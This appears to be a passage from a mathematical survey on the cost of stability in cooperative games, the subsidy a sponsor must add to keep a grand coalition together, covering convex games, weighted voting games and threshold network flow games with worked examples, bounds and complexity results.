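Small groups do not require a large subsidy if they all have a member in common. Suppose that the four trios without A can no longer win, which leaves ABC, ADE and AFG. A then has a veto, and giving A the whole prize satisfies all three trios, so the sponsor pays nothing. Small groups also do not require a large subsidy if no two of them share a member. Each can then work on its own, and in a superadditive game the grand coalition earns at least as much as all of them put together. The costly case is when every two groups share a member but no single player is in all of them. The sponsor then has to match many offers, although the players could take up only one of them at a time.

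The cost depends on this pattern, and changing a single trio can lower it. If ABC can no longer win but the other six trios can, the ratio drops from 7/3 to 2. The sponsor's cheapest arrangement gives ½ each to D, E, F and G, and nothing to A, B or C. Each remaining trio includes exactly two of the paid firms, so it receives 1. If instead ABC can win with D's help, the ratio is 2.2, and the cheapest arrangement gives 1/5 each to A, B and C, and 2/5 each to the other four. A group's ability to win without the others is therefore worth money to its members even if they never leave, and a sponsor could save money by removing that ability.

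### Convex games

A game is convex if, for any two groups S and T,

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

This condition is just superadditivity when S and T have no member in common, but it is stronger because it must also hold when they overlap. Equivalently, a player always adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. For example, suppose a messaging service earns 1 for every pair of its users. The second user adds 1, the third adds 2 and the fourth adds 3, so four users are worth 6.

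Convex games never need a subsidy. One stable division comes from putting the players in a queue and paying each one the amount that he or she adds to the players ahead. These payments add up to v(N), and any group S receives at least v(S). This is because each member of S has the same players ahead as in a queue of S alone in the same order, and possibly others, so by convexity he or she adds at least as much. In the messaging example, the payments are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first two users together receive 1, which is what they could earn as a pair, and every other pair receives more than it could earn alone.

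Every order of the queue gives a stable division, and averages of these divisions are stable too. In the messaging example, averaging over every order gives each user 1.5. Shapley's *Cores of Convex Games* (1971) showed that convex games have large cores with an especially regular structure.

The three partners who earn 12 together and 10 in pairs don't form a convex game, because the second partner to join adds 10 but the third adds only 2. The seven-firm game is even further from convex, because a firm that joins after a trio has won the contract adds nothing. Yet a game can be stable without being convex. If a pair of partners could earn only 7, the second partner would add 7 and the third would add 5, but an equal split of the 12 would still be in the core. If a game is convex, a sponsor knows that no subsidy is necessary, but a game that isn't convex may not need one either.

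### When separate teams earn more

Bachrach and colleagues observe that if a game isn't superadditive, the total payment can exceed √n times v(N), but it is still at most √n times the value of the best partition.

The reason is a second game, the superadditive cover, which Aumann and Jacques Drèze defined in 1974. It has the same players, but each group is worth the most its members could earn by dividing into one or more separate teams. Two groups with no member in common can keep their own best teams when they merge, so this game is superadditive. Its grand coalition is worth as much as the best partition in the original game. The same payments are stable in both games, because if every possible team receives at least what it could earn, any group made up of several teams receives at least their combined earnings. The smallest stable total is therefore also the same, and by the theorem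 it is at most √n times the value of the best partition.

Unlike the superadditive cover, Shapley and Shubik's cover lets players divide their time among overlapping groups. For the ten voters with a quota of four, the grand coalition is worth 1 in the original game, 2 in the superadditive cover and 2.5 in Shapley and Shubik's cover. The ratio of 2.5 to 2 is 1.25, well below √10 ≈ 3.16. It is also below the bound of 2 − 2/11 ≈ 1.82 for anonymous games, which applies here because the superadditive cover of an anonymous game is anonymous.

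With two teams of four, the sponsor pays the entire subsidy of 0.5 to the two voters left over, giving each of them 0.25, the same as a team member gets. Without this payment, either of them could offer to replace a team member for less than 0.25, and the other three members would gain by accepting.

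## Weighted voting games: a subsidy below the coalition's own value

A superadditive game with 91 players can require a subsidy of 8.1 times what the grand coalition earns. But in a weighted voting game where no two separate groups can both win, the subsidy is smaller than what the grand coalition earns, no matter how many players there are.

Shareholder meetings and councils of states decide by weighted voting. The notation [weights; quota] lists each player's votes, then the total a group needs to win the prize, again worth 1.

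### Equal votes

Suppose that n players have w votes each and the quota is q. A group wins if it has at least k members, where k is q/w rounded up to a whole number, written ⌈q/w⌉. Bachrach and colleagues give the exact ratio for this case:

relative cost of stability = n / ⌈q/w⌉.

Paying each player 1/k, for a total of n/k, is enough because every winning group has at least k members and so receives at least 1. No smaller total is enough. If the players sit in a circle, like the ten voters, each of the n groups of k neighbours wins and must receive at least 1, so the groups' payments add up to at least n. This sum counts each player k times, so the total paid is at least n/k.

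For example, suppose twelve states have three votes each and the quota is 20. Six states have only 18 votes, so it takes seven to win, and the ratio is 12/7 ≈ 1.71. Any quota from 19 to 21 gives the same result. With a quota of 24, two-thirds of the votes, eight states must agree and the ratio falls to 1.5. A quota of 34 or more requires all twelve, so each state has a veto and the sponsor pays nothing. A quota of 18 lets two separate groups of six win, so the ratio rises to 2 and the game is no longer superadditive. If the quota is three or less, each state can win alone and the ratio is 12. This is the highest possible ratio for twelve players in any monotone game, so a weighted voting structure does not guarantee a low subsidy.

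### Why the total stays below twice the prize

A simple game is superadditive exactly when two groups with no member in common cannot both win. Bachrach and colleagues prove that the relative cost of stability of a superadditive weighted voting game is less than 2, even if the votes are unequal.

An obvious way to pay the players is to give each one their number of votes divided by the quota q. Every winning group then gets at least 1, and the payments total the number of votes divided by q. This total is less than 2 if there are fewer than 2q votes, but a superadditive game can have 2q or more. For example, in [3,3,3; 4], any two players win and one alone loses, so two separate groups can never both win and the game is superadditive. But it has nine votes, so the payments total 9/4.

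The proof corrects for this by paying one player less. If some player can reach the quota alone, the others cannot win without that player, so that player has a veto and no subsidy is necessary. Otherwise, let S be the winning group with the fewest votes, and let j be a member of S with the fewest votes. Everyone except j gets their own votes divided by q, and j gets just enough to bring the total payment to S up to 1.

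These payments are stable because every winning group gets at least 1. A winning group without j gets at least 1 because all its members are paid at the full rate. A winning group with j has at least as many votes as S, so its other members have at least as many votes as the other members of S and are paid at least as much. With j's payment included, the group's total is at least 1.

The players in S get 1 in total. Because S wins, the players outside S cannot win together, so they have fewer than q votes and get less than 1 between them. The total payment is therefore less than 2. In [3,3,3; 4], the payments are ¾, ¼ and ¾, which add up to 7/4.

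A shorter proof often gives a lower total. Let q′ be the number of votes in S. Every winning group has at least q′ votes and every losing group has fewer, so changing the quota to q′ leaves the game the same. Paying each player their number of votes divided by q′ gives S exactly 1, and the players outside S together again get less than 1. In [3,3,3; 4], q′ is 6, so each player gets ½ and the total is 3/2, which is the minimum for this game.

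The prize covers the payment to S, so the subsidy is what the players outside S receive. If all the votes and the quota are whole numbers, those players have at most q − 1 votes, while S has at least q. The ratio is therefore at most

1 + (q − 1)/q = 2 − 1/q.

A direct argument also shows that no assignment of votes can reproduce the game of the seven firms. Each of the seven trios wins and the four firms outside it lose, so each trio would need more votes than those four firms combined. When these seven comparisons are added up, each firm's votes count three times on the winning side and four times on the losing side. Three times the total number of votes would then have to exceed four times the total, which is impossible.

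### Unequal votes can cost more than equal ones

In 2018 Bachrach and colleagues conjectured that equal votes are the worst case for superadditive weighted voting games. The highest ratio for n players would then be 2 − 2/(n + 1), the same as the bound for anonymous games.

The game with the founder and three investors, [2,1,1,1; 3], is a counterexample. It is superadditive because two separate winning groups would need six votes and there are only five. Its ratio, as shown earlier, is 5/3, which exceeds the conjectured maximum of 8/5. If the four players have equal votes, the ratio stays below 8/5, because the game is superadditive only if it takes three of them to win, and the ratio is then 4/3.

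The same idea works for any larger number of players. Give one player n − 2 votes and the other n − 1 players one vote each, with a quota of n − 1. The large player wins with any one of the others, and the small players win if they all join together. Paying everyone votes divided by the quota costs

(2n − 3)/(n − 1) = 2 − 1/(n − 1).

To check that this is the minimum, we can put a weight of 1/(n − 1) on each pair that includes the large player and (n − 2)/(n − 1) on the group of all the small players. The large player is in n − 1 pairs, whose weights add up to 1. Each small player is in one pair and in the group of small players, whose weights also add up to 1. All these groups win, and their total weight, 1 + (n − 2)/(n − 1), equals the total payment.

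This ratio is greater than the conjectured maximum for every n above 3, because 1/(n − 1) is then less than 2/(n + 1).

| Players | Conjectured maximum, 2 − 2/(n + 1) | One large player, 2 − 1/(n − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| 4 | 1.600 | 1.667 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 1.750 |
| 6 | 1.714 | 1.800 |
| 10 | 1.818 | 1.889 |
| 100 | 1.980 | 1.990 |

Some games have a higher ratio than those with one large player. With five players, [3,2,2,1,1; 5] has a ratio of 9/5, as shown in the previous section. With six players, [5,4,3,2,2,1; 9] has a ratio of 17/9 ≈ 1.889. Paying each player their votes divided by 9 costs 17/9, and a set of balanced weights shows that no smaller total is enough. If the players are labelled A to F in order of votes, the weights are 1/9 on AB, 5/9 on ACF, 3/9 on ADE, 2/9 on BCD, 2/9 on BCE and 4/9 on BDEF. Each of these groups has exactly nine votes, each player's weights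 add up to 1, and the total weight is 17/9.

The ratios of 5/3 for four players and 9/5 for five are the highest in any superadditive game of those sizes, so they are also the exact maximums for weighted voting games. For six players, the maximum for voting games is at least 17/9. It is less than 2, because 2 is the highest ratio in a superadditive game and a voting game cannot reach it.

In all these examples, a bare majority of the votes is enough to win, and the search for the worst case can be limited to such games. In a superadditive voting game, the players outside a winning group lose, so the group has more votes than they do. If the quota dropped to just over half of the votes, every group that wins now would still win, and others might begin to. The sponsor would have at least as many groups to satisfy, so the ratio could not fall.

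### Votes and bargaining strength

The conjecture does not seem to have been corrected in print, although published results were already enough to refute it. Those results concern the nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969 as a way of dividing a prize. It minimizes the largest amount by which any group's share falls short of what the group could earn alone, then the next largest shortfall, and so on.

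If a stable set of payments totals T, dividing each payment by T gives a division of the prize in which every winning group gets at least 1/T. The smallest stable total therefore corresponds to a division that gives the worst-paid winning group as much as possible, and the nucleolus is such a division. If the worst-paid winning group gets 3/5 of the prize under the nucleolus, the relative cost of stability is 5/3.

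Kurz, Napel and Nohn (2013), in *The nucleolus of large majority games*, use the founder's game as an example. Its nucleolus is (2/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5), which gives every winning group at least 3/5. This follows from a theorem that Bezalel Peleg proved in the 1960s for constant-sum games, in which a group wins exactly when the players outside it lose. If every minimal winning group in such a game has exactly q votes, the nucleolus divides the prize in proportion to votes. *Bilateral symmetry and modified Pascal triangles in Parsimonious games* (2014) adds that these games can always be written with whole-number votes that total 2q − 1. The ratio is then (2q − 1)/q, or 2 − 1/q, which is the upper bound derived above.

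Kurz and colleagues begin with the votes 6, 4, 3 and 2 and a quota of 8. The player with six votes can win with any one of the others, and the other three can win together, so this is the founder's game again. But paying in proportion to these votes would cost 15/8 instead of 5/3. The players with four, three and two votes have the same bargaining strength, so the sponsor would be paying for differences in votes that don't affect who wins.

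A player can have votes but no power. Kurz and colleagues mention that Luxembourg once had 1/17 of the votes in what is now the Council of the European Union but no power. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, Luxembourg had one, and the quota was 12. Every other country had an even number of votes, so Luxembourg's vote could never raise a total from 11 to 12. If the six countries had been dividing a prize, paying them in proportion to their votes would have cost 17/12 ≈ 1.42. Paying ⅓ to each of the large countries, 1/6 each to Belgium and the Netherlands, and nothing to Luxembourg would have cost only 4/3. A weight of ⅓ on the group of the three large countries, and ⅓ on each group of two large countries with Belgium and the Netherlands, shows that this is the minimum.

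These differences matter less if no player has a large share of the votes. Let V be the total number of votes and m the largest number that any one player has. Then

V/(q + m) ≤ relative cost of stability ≤ V/q.

Paying players in proportion to their votes gives the upper limit. The lower limit comes from building a group by adding players in order of pay per vote, lowest first, until the group wins. This group has fewer than q + m votes, and its pay per vote is no higher than the average for all players. If the total payment were less than V/(q + m), the group would receive less than the 1 it could earn on its own, so it would leave. Kurz and colleagues use the same construction to prove that the nucleolus approaches proportionality as each player's share of the votes shrinks.

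In an assembly with 1,000 votes where nobody has more than 20, a quota of 501 gives a ratio between 1.92 and 2.00, so the subsidy is almost as large as the prize. A quota of 667 gives a ratio between 1.45 and 1.50. Moving from a simple majority to a two-thirds majority therefore cuts the subsidy roughly in half, however the votes are distributed within that limit. In some large assemblies, paying players in proportion to their votes requires only the minimum subsidy. Kurz and colleagues give an example with 900 players, of whom 300 have four votes, 300 have three and 300 have two. With a quota of 1,500 out of 2,700, the nucleolus is proportional to votes, and the ratio is exactly 1.8.

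### Games that are nearly voting games

Many simple games cannot be represented exactly by weighted votes. *On α-roughly weighted games* (Freixas and Kurz, 2011) measures how close a game comes by the smallest α, with α at least 1, for which some weights give every winning group at least 1 and every losing group at most α. For any weighted voting game, this α is 1. Freixas and Kurz show that it never exceeds a simple game's relative cost of stability, because stable payments can serve as the weights. They give every winning group at least 1, and no group can get more than the total.

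A game that needs only a small subsidy to stabilise is therefore always fairly close to a voting game. But a voting game can need a large subsidy if it isn't superadditive, as when each of the twelve states can win alone.

A constant-sum simple game is a weighted voting game exactly when its relative cost of stability is below 2. To see why a value below 2 is sufficient, suppose stable payments have total T. The players outside a losing group win, so they get at least 1, which leaves the losing group at most T − 1. If T is less than 2, every losing group gets less than 1, so the payments can serve as voting weights with a quota of 1.

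Einy and Haimanko (2026), in *Large player classes and approximately weighted voting*, study games just beyond this border. They consider weights that add up to 1 and ask by how much the heaviest losing group outweighs the lightest winning one. Let ε be the smallest value that any choice of weights can achieve. Their formula for ε in constant-sum games implies that

relative cost of stability = 2/(1 − ε).

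In the seven-firm game, the best choice is to give each firm a weight of 1/7. A losing group of four then outweighs a winning group of three by 1/7, and the formula gives 2/(6/7) = 7/3, as before.

Their main theorem limits ε in games where any two groups can be compared, meaning that one is at least as useful as the other to every set of outsiders it might join. Suppose such a game has d types of interchangeable players and at least m players of each type. Then ε is at most (log₂ d + 2)/m. With four types and at least 100 players of each, ε is at most 0.04, so such a constant-sum game has a ratio of at most 2/0.96 ≈ 2.08. The sponsor would then have to add at most about 1.08 times the prize, even if no assignment of votes fits the game exactly.

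### Why the exact subsidy can be hard to find

A sponsor who knows that a voting game is superadditive can be sure that a subsidy equal to the prize is enough. Working out whether a smaller one is enough can be much harder. Bachrach and colleagues prove this with a reduction from Partition, the standard computer science problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two parts with the same sum.

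Any such list, with sum 2K, can be turned into a game with quota K by making each number a player with that many votes. The question is then whether a subsidy of (K − 1)/(K + 1), which would make the total payment 2K/(K + 1), is enough.

If the list has an equal split, each half has K votes and wins. Each half must receive at least 1, so the total must be at least 2, and the proposed subsidy is too small. If the list has no equal split, no group has exactly K votes, so every winning group has at least K + 1. Paying each player their number of votes divided by K + 1 then gives every winning group at least 1. These payments total 2K/(K + 1), so the subsidy is enough. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the subsidy is enough could therefore quickly solve Partition.

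For example, the numbers 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 add up to 30, so K is 15. They split equally into 8 + 7 and 6 + 5 + 4, so the game needs a subsidy of 1. The numbers 9, 9, 4, 4 and 4 also add up to 30 but have no equal split, so a subsidy of 14/16 = 0.875 is enough. The smallest sufficient subsidy is 0.75, because this is the same game as [2,2,1,1,1; 4]. It is easy to check five numbers for an equal split, but the number of possible splits doubles with each additional number.

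The sponsor's question is coNP-complete. This means that a "no" answer always has a short proof, and that no problem with this property is harder. A fast method for all cases would exist only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A short proof that a subsidy is too small consists of at most n winning groups with balanced weights, because an optimal solution at a corner of the dual program has at most n positive weights. The same construction shows that checking whether a particular set of payments is stable is also coNP-complete. A single winning group that gets less than 1 proves that the payments are not stable.

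When the list has an equal split, two separate groups can each win, so the game built by the reduction is not superadditive. The proof therefore doesn't show that the problem stays hard for a sponsor who already knows that the game is superadditive.

*Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* (2023) reviews hardness results similar to those for voting games, covering network flow games with a threshold and subadditive cost-sharing games in general.

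### An exact method for small numbers of votes

The hard cases arise only when the numbers of votes have many digits. If the total number of votes is moderate, dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining solutions to smaller ones, can find the winning group that receives the lowest total payment under any proposed division. That group has the most to gain by leaving.

The method processes the players one at a time. For each number of votes, a table records the lowest total payment to any group with exactly that many votes among the players processed so far. When the method reaches a player with w votes and payment p, the new entry for x votes is the smaller of the old entry for x, which leaves the player out, and the old entry for x − w plus p, which includes the player.

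Suppose a sponsor facing [3,2,2,1,1; 5] proposes payments of 0.50, 0.40, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25. They add up to 1.80, which is the right total for this game. To test the proposal, we add players one at a time and track the lowest-paid group for each number of votes. After the first three players, the lowest-paid group with four votes is the two players with two votes each, who receive 0.80. Adding the fourth player lowers this to 0.75, the combined payment to that player and the player with three votes. After all five players, the lowest-paid group with exactly five votes is the player with three votes and a player with two, who receive 0.90. Every group with more votes receives at least 1.15. The proposal fails because the group receiving 0.90 could earn 1 on its own. Payments of 0.60, 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.20 would have worked with the same total.

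With 50 players and 10,000 votes in total, the table has about 500,000 entries, while the players can form more than 10¹⁵ groups. The ellipsoid method, using this procedure as its separation oracle, finds the exact subsidy in time polynomial in the number of players and the number of votes they hold. But a company may have a billion shares, and adding one digit to every player's vote count makes the table ten times longer.

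### Approximating the subsidy when the votes are large

When the numbers of votes are large, Bachrach and colleagues round the payments, since a tiny increase in a payment costs the sponsor almost nothing. They keep the votes exact because a single vote can decide whether a group wins.

The algorithm tries subsidies of δ, 2δ, 3δ and so on, where δ is a small step. For each subsidy, the ellipsoid method proposes payments, and the algorithm rounds each one up to a multiple of δ/n. Rounding limits the number of possible payments, so the algorithm can swap the roles of votes and payments in the table and record, for each total payment, the most votes that a group receiving that total can have.

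If some winning group gets less than 1 after rounding up, it also got less than 1 before, so the ellipsoid method can use that group's constraint to make a new proposal. If there is no such group, the rounded payments are stable and the algorithm stops. Rounding adds at most δ/n to each of the n payments, so their total is at most δ more than in the proposal. The algorithm's answer is at most 2δ above the smallest sufficient subsidy.

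In a simple game where no player has a veto, each group of n − 1 players wins and must get at least 1. Adding up the payments to these n groups counts each player n − 1 times, so the total payment is at least n/(n − 1) and the subsidy is at least 1/(n − 1). (Bachrach and colleagues use the slightly weaker bound of 1/n.) Making δ small enough relative to this bound keeps the algorithm's error of 2δ within any chosen percentage of the true subsidy.

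The running time grows polynomially with the number of players, the number of digits in the vote counts and the precision required. For 50 players and an error of at most 1%, the algorithm rounds payments to multiples of 1/500,000 of the prize. Each table then has about 25 million entries, which a computer can handle even if every player has billions of votes.

### A rule that needs no calculation

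A sponsor can more simply pay each player the smaller of 1 and their votes divided by the quota. This is always stable because every winning group gets at least 1. Either some member gets 1, or every member gets their votes divided by the quota, and these payments add up to at least 1 because the group's votes meet the quota. Bachrach and colleagues prove that the total is never more than twice the smallest stable total, whether or not the game is superadditive.

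The argument starts with the players who can win alone. Each gets 1 under the rule and must get at least 1 under any stable payments. We then add the other players to groups one at a time, closing each group as soon as it reaches the quota. This produces g winning groups and possibly some leftover players, who have fewer than q votes between them. Each winning group has fewer than 2q votes, because it had fewer than q before its last member joined, and that member has fewer than q.

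If these players together have at most 2gq votes, the rule pays them at most 2g. Any stable payments give each of the g groups at least 1, so the rule costs at most twice the minimum.

If the players together have more than 2gq votes and g is at least 1, the rule pays them less than 2g + 1. Take one of the winning groups together with the leftover players. This set has more than 2q votes, because the other g − 1 groups have fewer than 2q each. Divide it into the last member to join the group, the rest of the group, and the leftover players. Each part has fewer than q votes, so any two parts have more than q and can win. As with the three partners, the three parts must therefore receive at least 3/2 in total. Stable payments then total at least (g − 1) + 3/2 = g + ½, which is more than half of what the rule pays.

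In the remaining case, the players who cannot win alone would still lose if they all joined together. Under the rule, they receive less than 1 in total. Since the grand coalition wins, at least one other player must be able to win alone, so the total payment is again less than twice the minimum.

The guarantee applies to the total payment, not the subsidy. In 2009 Bachrach and colleagues showed that the factor of 2 cannot be improved, using a two-player game in which each player has slightly less than the quota. In [0.99, 0.99; 1], for example, both players have a veto and no subsidy is necessary, but the rule pays 1.98. A sponsor should therefore check for veto players first. A player has a veto if the other players' votes add up to less than the quota, so this takes only n checks.

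## Flow networks: the subsidy and the narrowest cut

In a weighted voting game, any coalition whose votes reach the quota wins. A coalition of pipeline, cable or railway owners needs enough capacity, but its links must also form a route.

A threshold network flow game takes this into account. One-way links form a network from a source to a sink, and each link has a capacity, the most it can carry at once. Each player owns one link. A group wins a prize worth 1 if its links alone can carry a required flow, k, from the source to the sink. Resnick and colleagues worked out how large the total payment to the owners must be to keep them all together. This total includes the prize, so the subsidy from an outsider, such as a government, is 1 less.

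### Flows and cuts

A flow sends some amount along each link, within the link's capacity, so that whatever enters an intermediate point also leaves it. If we divide the points into two sides, with the source on one and the sink on the other, the links that lead from the source's side to the sink's side form a cut. The capacity of a cut is the sum of the capacities of its links. Everything that reaches the sink has to cross every cut, so no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest possible flow, F, equals the capacity of the narrowest cut.

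Computers can find the largest flow quickly, even in big networks. They can therefore check easily for veto players by removing one link at a time and testing whether the rest can still carry k. If every capacity is a whole number, some largest flow sends a whole number of units along each link. When every capacity is 1, such a flow uses each link fully or not at all, so it splits into F paths that share no link.

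### When one open path is enough

Suppose three railways run from a mine to a port, and two shipping lines run from the port to a customer. Any group with a railway and a shipping line can deliver the ore and win the prize of 1. Two such groups can form with no member in common, and each must receive at least 1, so the payments must total at least 2. Paying each shipping line 1 is enough, since every route includes one of them. The prize covers only 1 of this total, so the sponsor has to add 1.

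The only stable division of the 2 gives the railways nothing, even though no ore can reach the port without a railway. If we leave out any one railway, the other two can still form separate routes with the two shipping lines. Those routes must receive 1 each, which leaves nothing for the third railway.

In any network where a single path is enough to win, the smallest stable total is the largest number of paths that share no link. The total can't be lower, because each of these paths wins on its own and so must receive at least 1. If every link has a capacity of 1, then by the max-flow min-cut theorem the narrowest cut has as many links as there are separate paths. Paying 1 to each link in that cut is enough, because every path crosses it.

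Now suppose that all the ore must pass through one tunnel before it reaches the railways. The tunnel's owner has a veto, so the sponsor pays nothing. A second tunnel with a different owner would bring the subsidy back to 1. Spare links protect a network against breakdowns, but they can also raise the subsidy needed to keep the owners together.

### Larger flows

For a general threshold k, the smallest stable total is at most F/k. The sponsor can pay each link in the narrowest cut its capacity divided by k, and pay the other links nothing. These payments add up to F/k. A winning group carries at least k across the cut, so its links there have a combined capacity of at least k and receive at least 1 in total. If the network can carry only the flow the prize requires, F equals k and no subsidy is needed.

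The bound is exact if every link has the same capacity b and the threshold is a whole multiple of it, k = rb. The narrowest cut then has d = F/b links, so the network contains d paths that share no link. Any r of these paths win together, just like any r of d voters with one vote each and a quota of r. The total must therefore be at least d/r = F/k.

With other thresholds, F/k can be higher than necessary. Three parallel links with a capacity of 3 each and a threshold of 4 give the same game as the voting game [3,3,3; 4], so a total of 3/2 is enough, although F/k is 9/4. Any weighted voting game becomes a flow game if we draw one link from source to sink for each voter, with a capacity equal to the voter's votes.

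Every cut of a network defines a weighted voting game among the owners of its links, with the links' capacities as votes and k as the quota. Resnick and colleagues show that the smallest stable total for this voting game is enough for the network. Any group that can carry k has at least k votes in the cut, so payments that satisfy every winning group of voters also satisfy every winning group in the network. A sponsor can therefore use the methods for voting games on any cut, not just the narrowest.

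### Stages in series

The railways and the shipping lines are two stages in series. The smallest stable total is 3 for the railways alone, 2 for the shipping lines alone, and 2 for both together. In general, when stages are in series and each must carry k, the smallest stable total for the whole network is the lowest of the stages' smallest stable totals.

That amount is enough because the sponsor can pay the owners in the cheapest stage and no one else. Any group that wins in the whole network also has enough links to win in that stage.

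To see why a lower total fails, suppose that two stages would need totals of T₁ and T₂, and that their owners now receive P₁ and P₂. Some winning group in the first stage receives at most P₁/T₁. If they all received more, multiplying the payments by T₁/P₁ would give each of them more than 1 for a total of T₁, and so T₁ would not be the smallest stable total. Likewise, some winning group in the second stage receives at most P₂/T₂. These two groups can carry k through the whole network together, and they receive at most

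P₁/T₁ + P₂/T₂.

If P₁ + P₂ is less than both T₁ and T₂, this sum is less than 1, so the two groups will leave together. Adding stages one at a time extends the proof to any number of them.

A stage with more capacity can be cheaper to pay. Suppose the threshold is 4, the first stage has eight links with a capacity of 1 each, and the second has three links with a capacity of 3 each. The first stage has less total capacity, 8 against 9, but its owners would need a total payment of 8/4 = 2. The second stage's owners need only 3/2, so the sponsor should pay them and add half the prize.

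The series result also saves a lot of calculation. In a network with twenty stages of ten links each, the 200 owners can form about 10⁶⁰ groups. Instead of considering them all, the sponsor can solve twenty small linear programs, each with 1,023 groups, and take the lowest answer.

It matters here that every winning group earns the same amount. *Cooperative Weakest Link Games* (Bachrach, Lev and colleagues, 2014) studies networks in which a path is worth as much as its weakest link and a group earns the value of its best path. One example is a travel package whose appeal depends on the worse of its flight and its hotel. If two networks are alternative ways to do the same job, their stable totals add up, because no path uses both. For stages in series, according to the paper, the subsidy is the smallest of the stages' subsidies, after lowering any quality that the other stages cannot match.

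That rule can give too high a figure. Suppose one airline has quality 2, two budget airlines have quality 1, and two hotels have quality 2. The best package is worth 2. Paying only the airlines would take 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, and paying only the hotels would take 2 + 2 = 4, so the rule gives a subsidy of 2. But paying 1 to the better airline and 1 to each hotel is stable and costs only 3. A package then receives 2 with the better airline and 1 with a budget airline, which is exactly what it is worth. The total cannot be lower, because the better airline and one hotel need 2, while a budget airline and the other hotel need 1. The true subsidy is therefore 1. Spreading payments over both stages saves money here, which never happens when every winning group earns the same prize.

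### Why the threshold causes the instability

Suppose the customer pays 1 per shipload instead of a single prize, and each railway and shipping line can carry one shipload. Together, the five companies can then deliver two shiploads and earn 2. Paying each shipping line 1 is still stable, and the companies now earn enough to cover these payments without a sponsor.

The same method works in any network where every link has an owner and a group earns the amount of flow it can carry. The owner of each link in the narrowest cut receives that link's capacity. These payments add up to F, the grand coalition's earnings. No group can carry more flow than its own links in the cut allow, so no group can gain by leaving. Removing players leaves another flow network, so every smaller group can also divide its own earnings stably. Game theorists call a game with this property totally balanced.

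In *Totally Balanced Games and Games of Flow* (1982), Ehud Kalai and Eitan Zemel proved the converse, that every totally balanced game is a flow game of this kind. Their proof represents such a game as the minimum of several additive games, in which each player is worth a fixed amount and a group is worth the sum. Stages in series produce this minimum if each player may own a link in every stage, because the stage where the group has least capacity limits the flow. In *Generalized Network Problems Yielding Totally Balanced Games* (1982), they showed that a wider class of optimization problems, including many other versions of network flow, also gives games with non-empty cores.

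A threshold breaks this link between what the whole group earns and what its parts could earn. If a coalition wins a single prize of 1 for delivering at least one shipload, the five companies together earn 1 instead of 2, but two separate routes could still earn 1 each. Aziz, Brandt and Harrenstein (2010) point out in *Monotone cooperative games and their threshold versions* that a threshold can also empty the core in other kinds of game, including matching games and games in which players combine skills.

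Threshold flow games need not be superadditive, because separate groups can both win, so the √n bound does not apply to them. When one path is enough to win, the whole subsidy makes up for the prizes players give up by working as a single team. Fang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *The Least-core and Nucleolus of Path Cooperative Games*, observe that the superadditive cover of this single-path game is the game in which a group's payoff is its maximum flow, so a sponsor who accepted separate teams would pay nothing.

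That is no longer true when a group needs several paths. For example, three separate paths with capacity 1 each and a threshold of 2 form the same game as the majority committee of three. Only one group can win at a time, but the owners still need a total of 3/2. In general, if F is less than 2k, two separate groups cannot both win, and the F/k bound keeps the subsidy below the value of the prize.

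Instability can also arise without a threshold if some links are public and anyone may use them. Suppose the three railways still have private owners, but the ore leaves the port through two public shipping channels, and the customer pays for each shipload. Each railway alone can deliver one shipload, while all three together can deliver only two. They need a total of 3, so the sponsor must add 1. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Approximate Core and Nucleon of Flow Games with Public Arcs*, prove a general formula for networks where every link has a capacity of 1 and every path includes a private link. They state it in terms of how far each group's pay must fall short of its value, a measure that Bousquet and colleagues show is equivalent to the relative cost of stability. In those terms,

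relative cost of stability = (links in the smallest cut made up only of private links) / F.

For the railways this is 3/2. The owners need no subsidy when one of the narrowest cuts contains no public link, because the sponsor's usual method of paying those who own the links in that cut then works.

### Checking whether payments are stable

Finding F/k is quick, but checking whether a given set of payments is stable can be very hard. Resnick and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete, as it is for weighted voting games. Finding the smallest subsidy is hard too, because the hard voting games from the previous section are also flow games.

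The difficulty comes from links that a group uses only in part. A breakaway group must match the full payment to every owner it includes, even if it needs only a tenth of that owner's capacity. If payments were proportional to use, a standard minimum-cost flow algorithm would find the lowest-paid winning group. This algorithm works when all capacities are equal, because the group can then use each link fully or not at all.

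Pacchiano and Bachrach (2019), in *Computing Stable Solutions in Threshold Network Flow Games With Bounded Treewidth*, give an algorithm for networks with unequal capacities that are close to being trees. They measure closeness by treewidth, which is low for networks that can be split apart by removing a few points at a time, such as those built by joining smaller networks in series or in parallel. For a fixed treewidth and small whole-number capacities, the algorithm takes polynomial time to find the group with the most to gain by leaving. With this procedure, the ellipsoid method can find the exact subsidy. The algorithm's running time rises very steeply with treewidth, so it is of little use for densely connected networks.

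Unequal capacities also cause problems in games where a group earns the amount of flow it can carry. Paying the owners of the links in the narrowest cut is always stable, and this division is easy to find. But *Flow Games with Public Arcs* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) cites a proof that checking whether any other proposed division is stable is NP-hard, so owners who want to negotiate a different one may have no efficient way to check it.

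### Blocking paths instead of opening them

*Path Disruption Games* (Bachrach and Porat, 2010) reverses the players' task. The players control the intermediate points of a network, such as checkpoints on roads, and a group wins if it can block every path from an intruder's starting point to a target.

In these games, the subsidy depends on the shortest path instead of the narrowest cut. Persien, Rey and Rothe (2016), in *Cost of Stability and Least Core in Path-Disruption Games*, prove that if the shortest path has ℓ links, the smallest sufficient subsidy is ℓ − 2. Such a path passes ℓ − 1 players, and paying each of them 1 is enough, because a group that includes none of them leaves the path open. No smaller total works, which can be shown by grouping the players by their distance from the starting point. The intruder moves one link at a time and cannot skip a distance, so the players at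 each distance from 1 to ℓ − 1 can block every path by themselves. Each of these groups must therefore receive at least 1. Since the groups don't overlap, the total must be at least ℓ − 1. The prize covers 1 of this, which leaves a subsidy of ℓ − 2.

For example, suppose an intruder must pass one of two outer guards and then one of three inner guards. The shortest path has three links, so the sponsor must add 1. If some path had only one guard, that guard would have a veto and no subsidy would be necessary. A third ring of guards would raise the subsidy to 2, because the guards in each ring could stop the intruder without the others.

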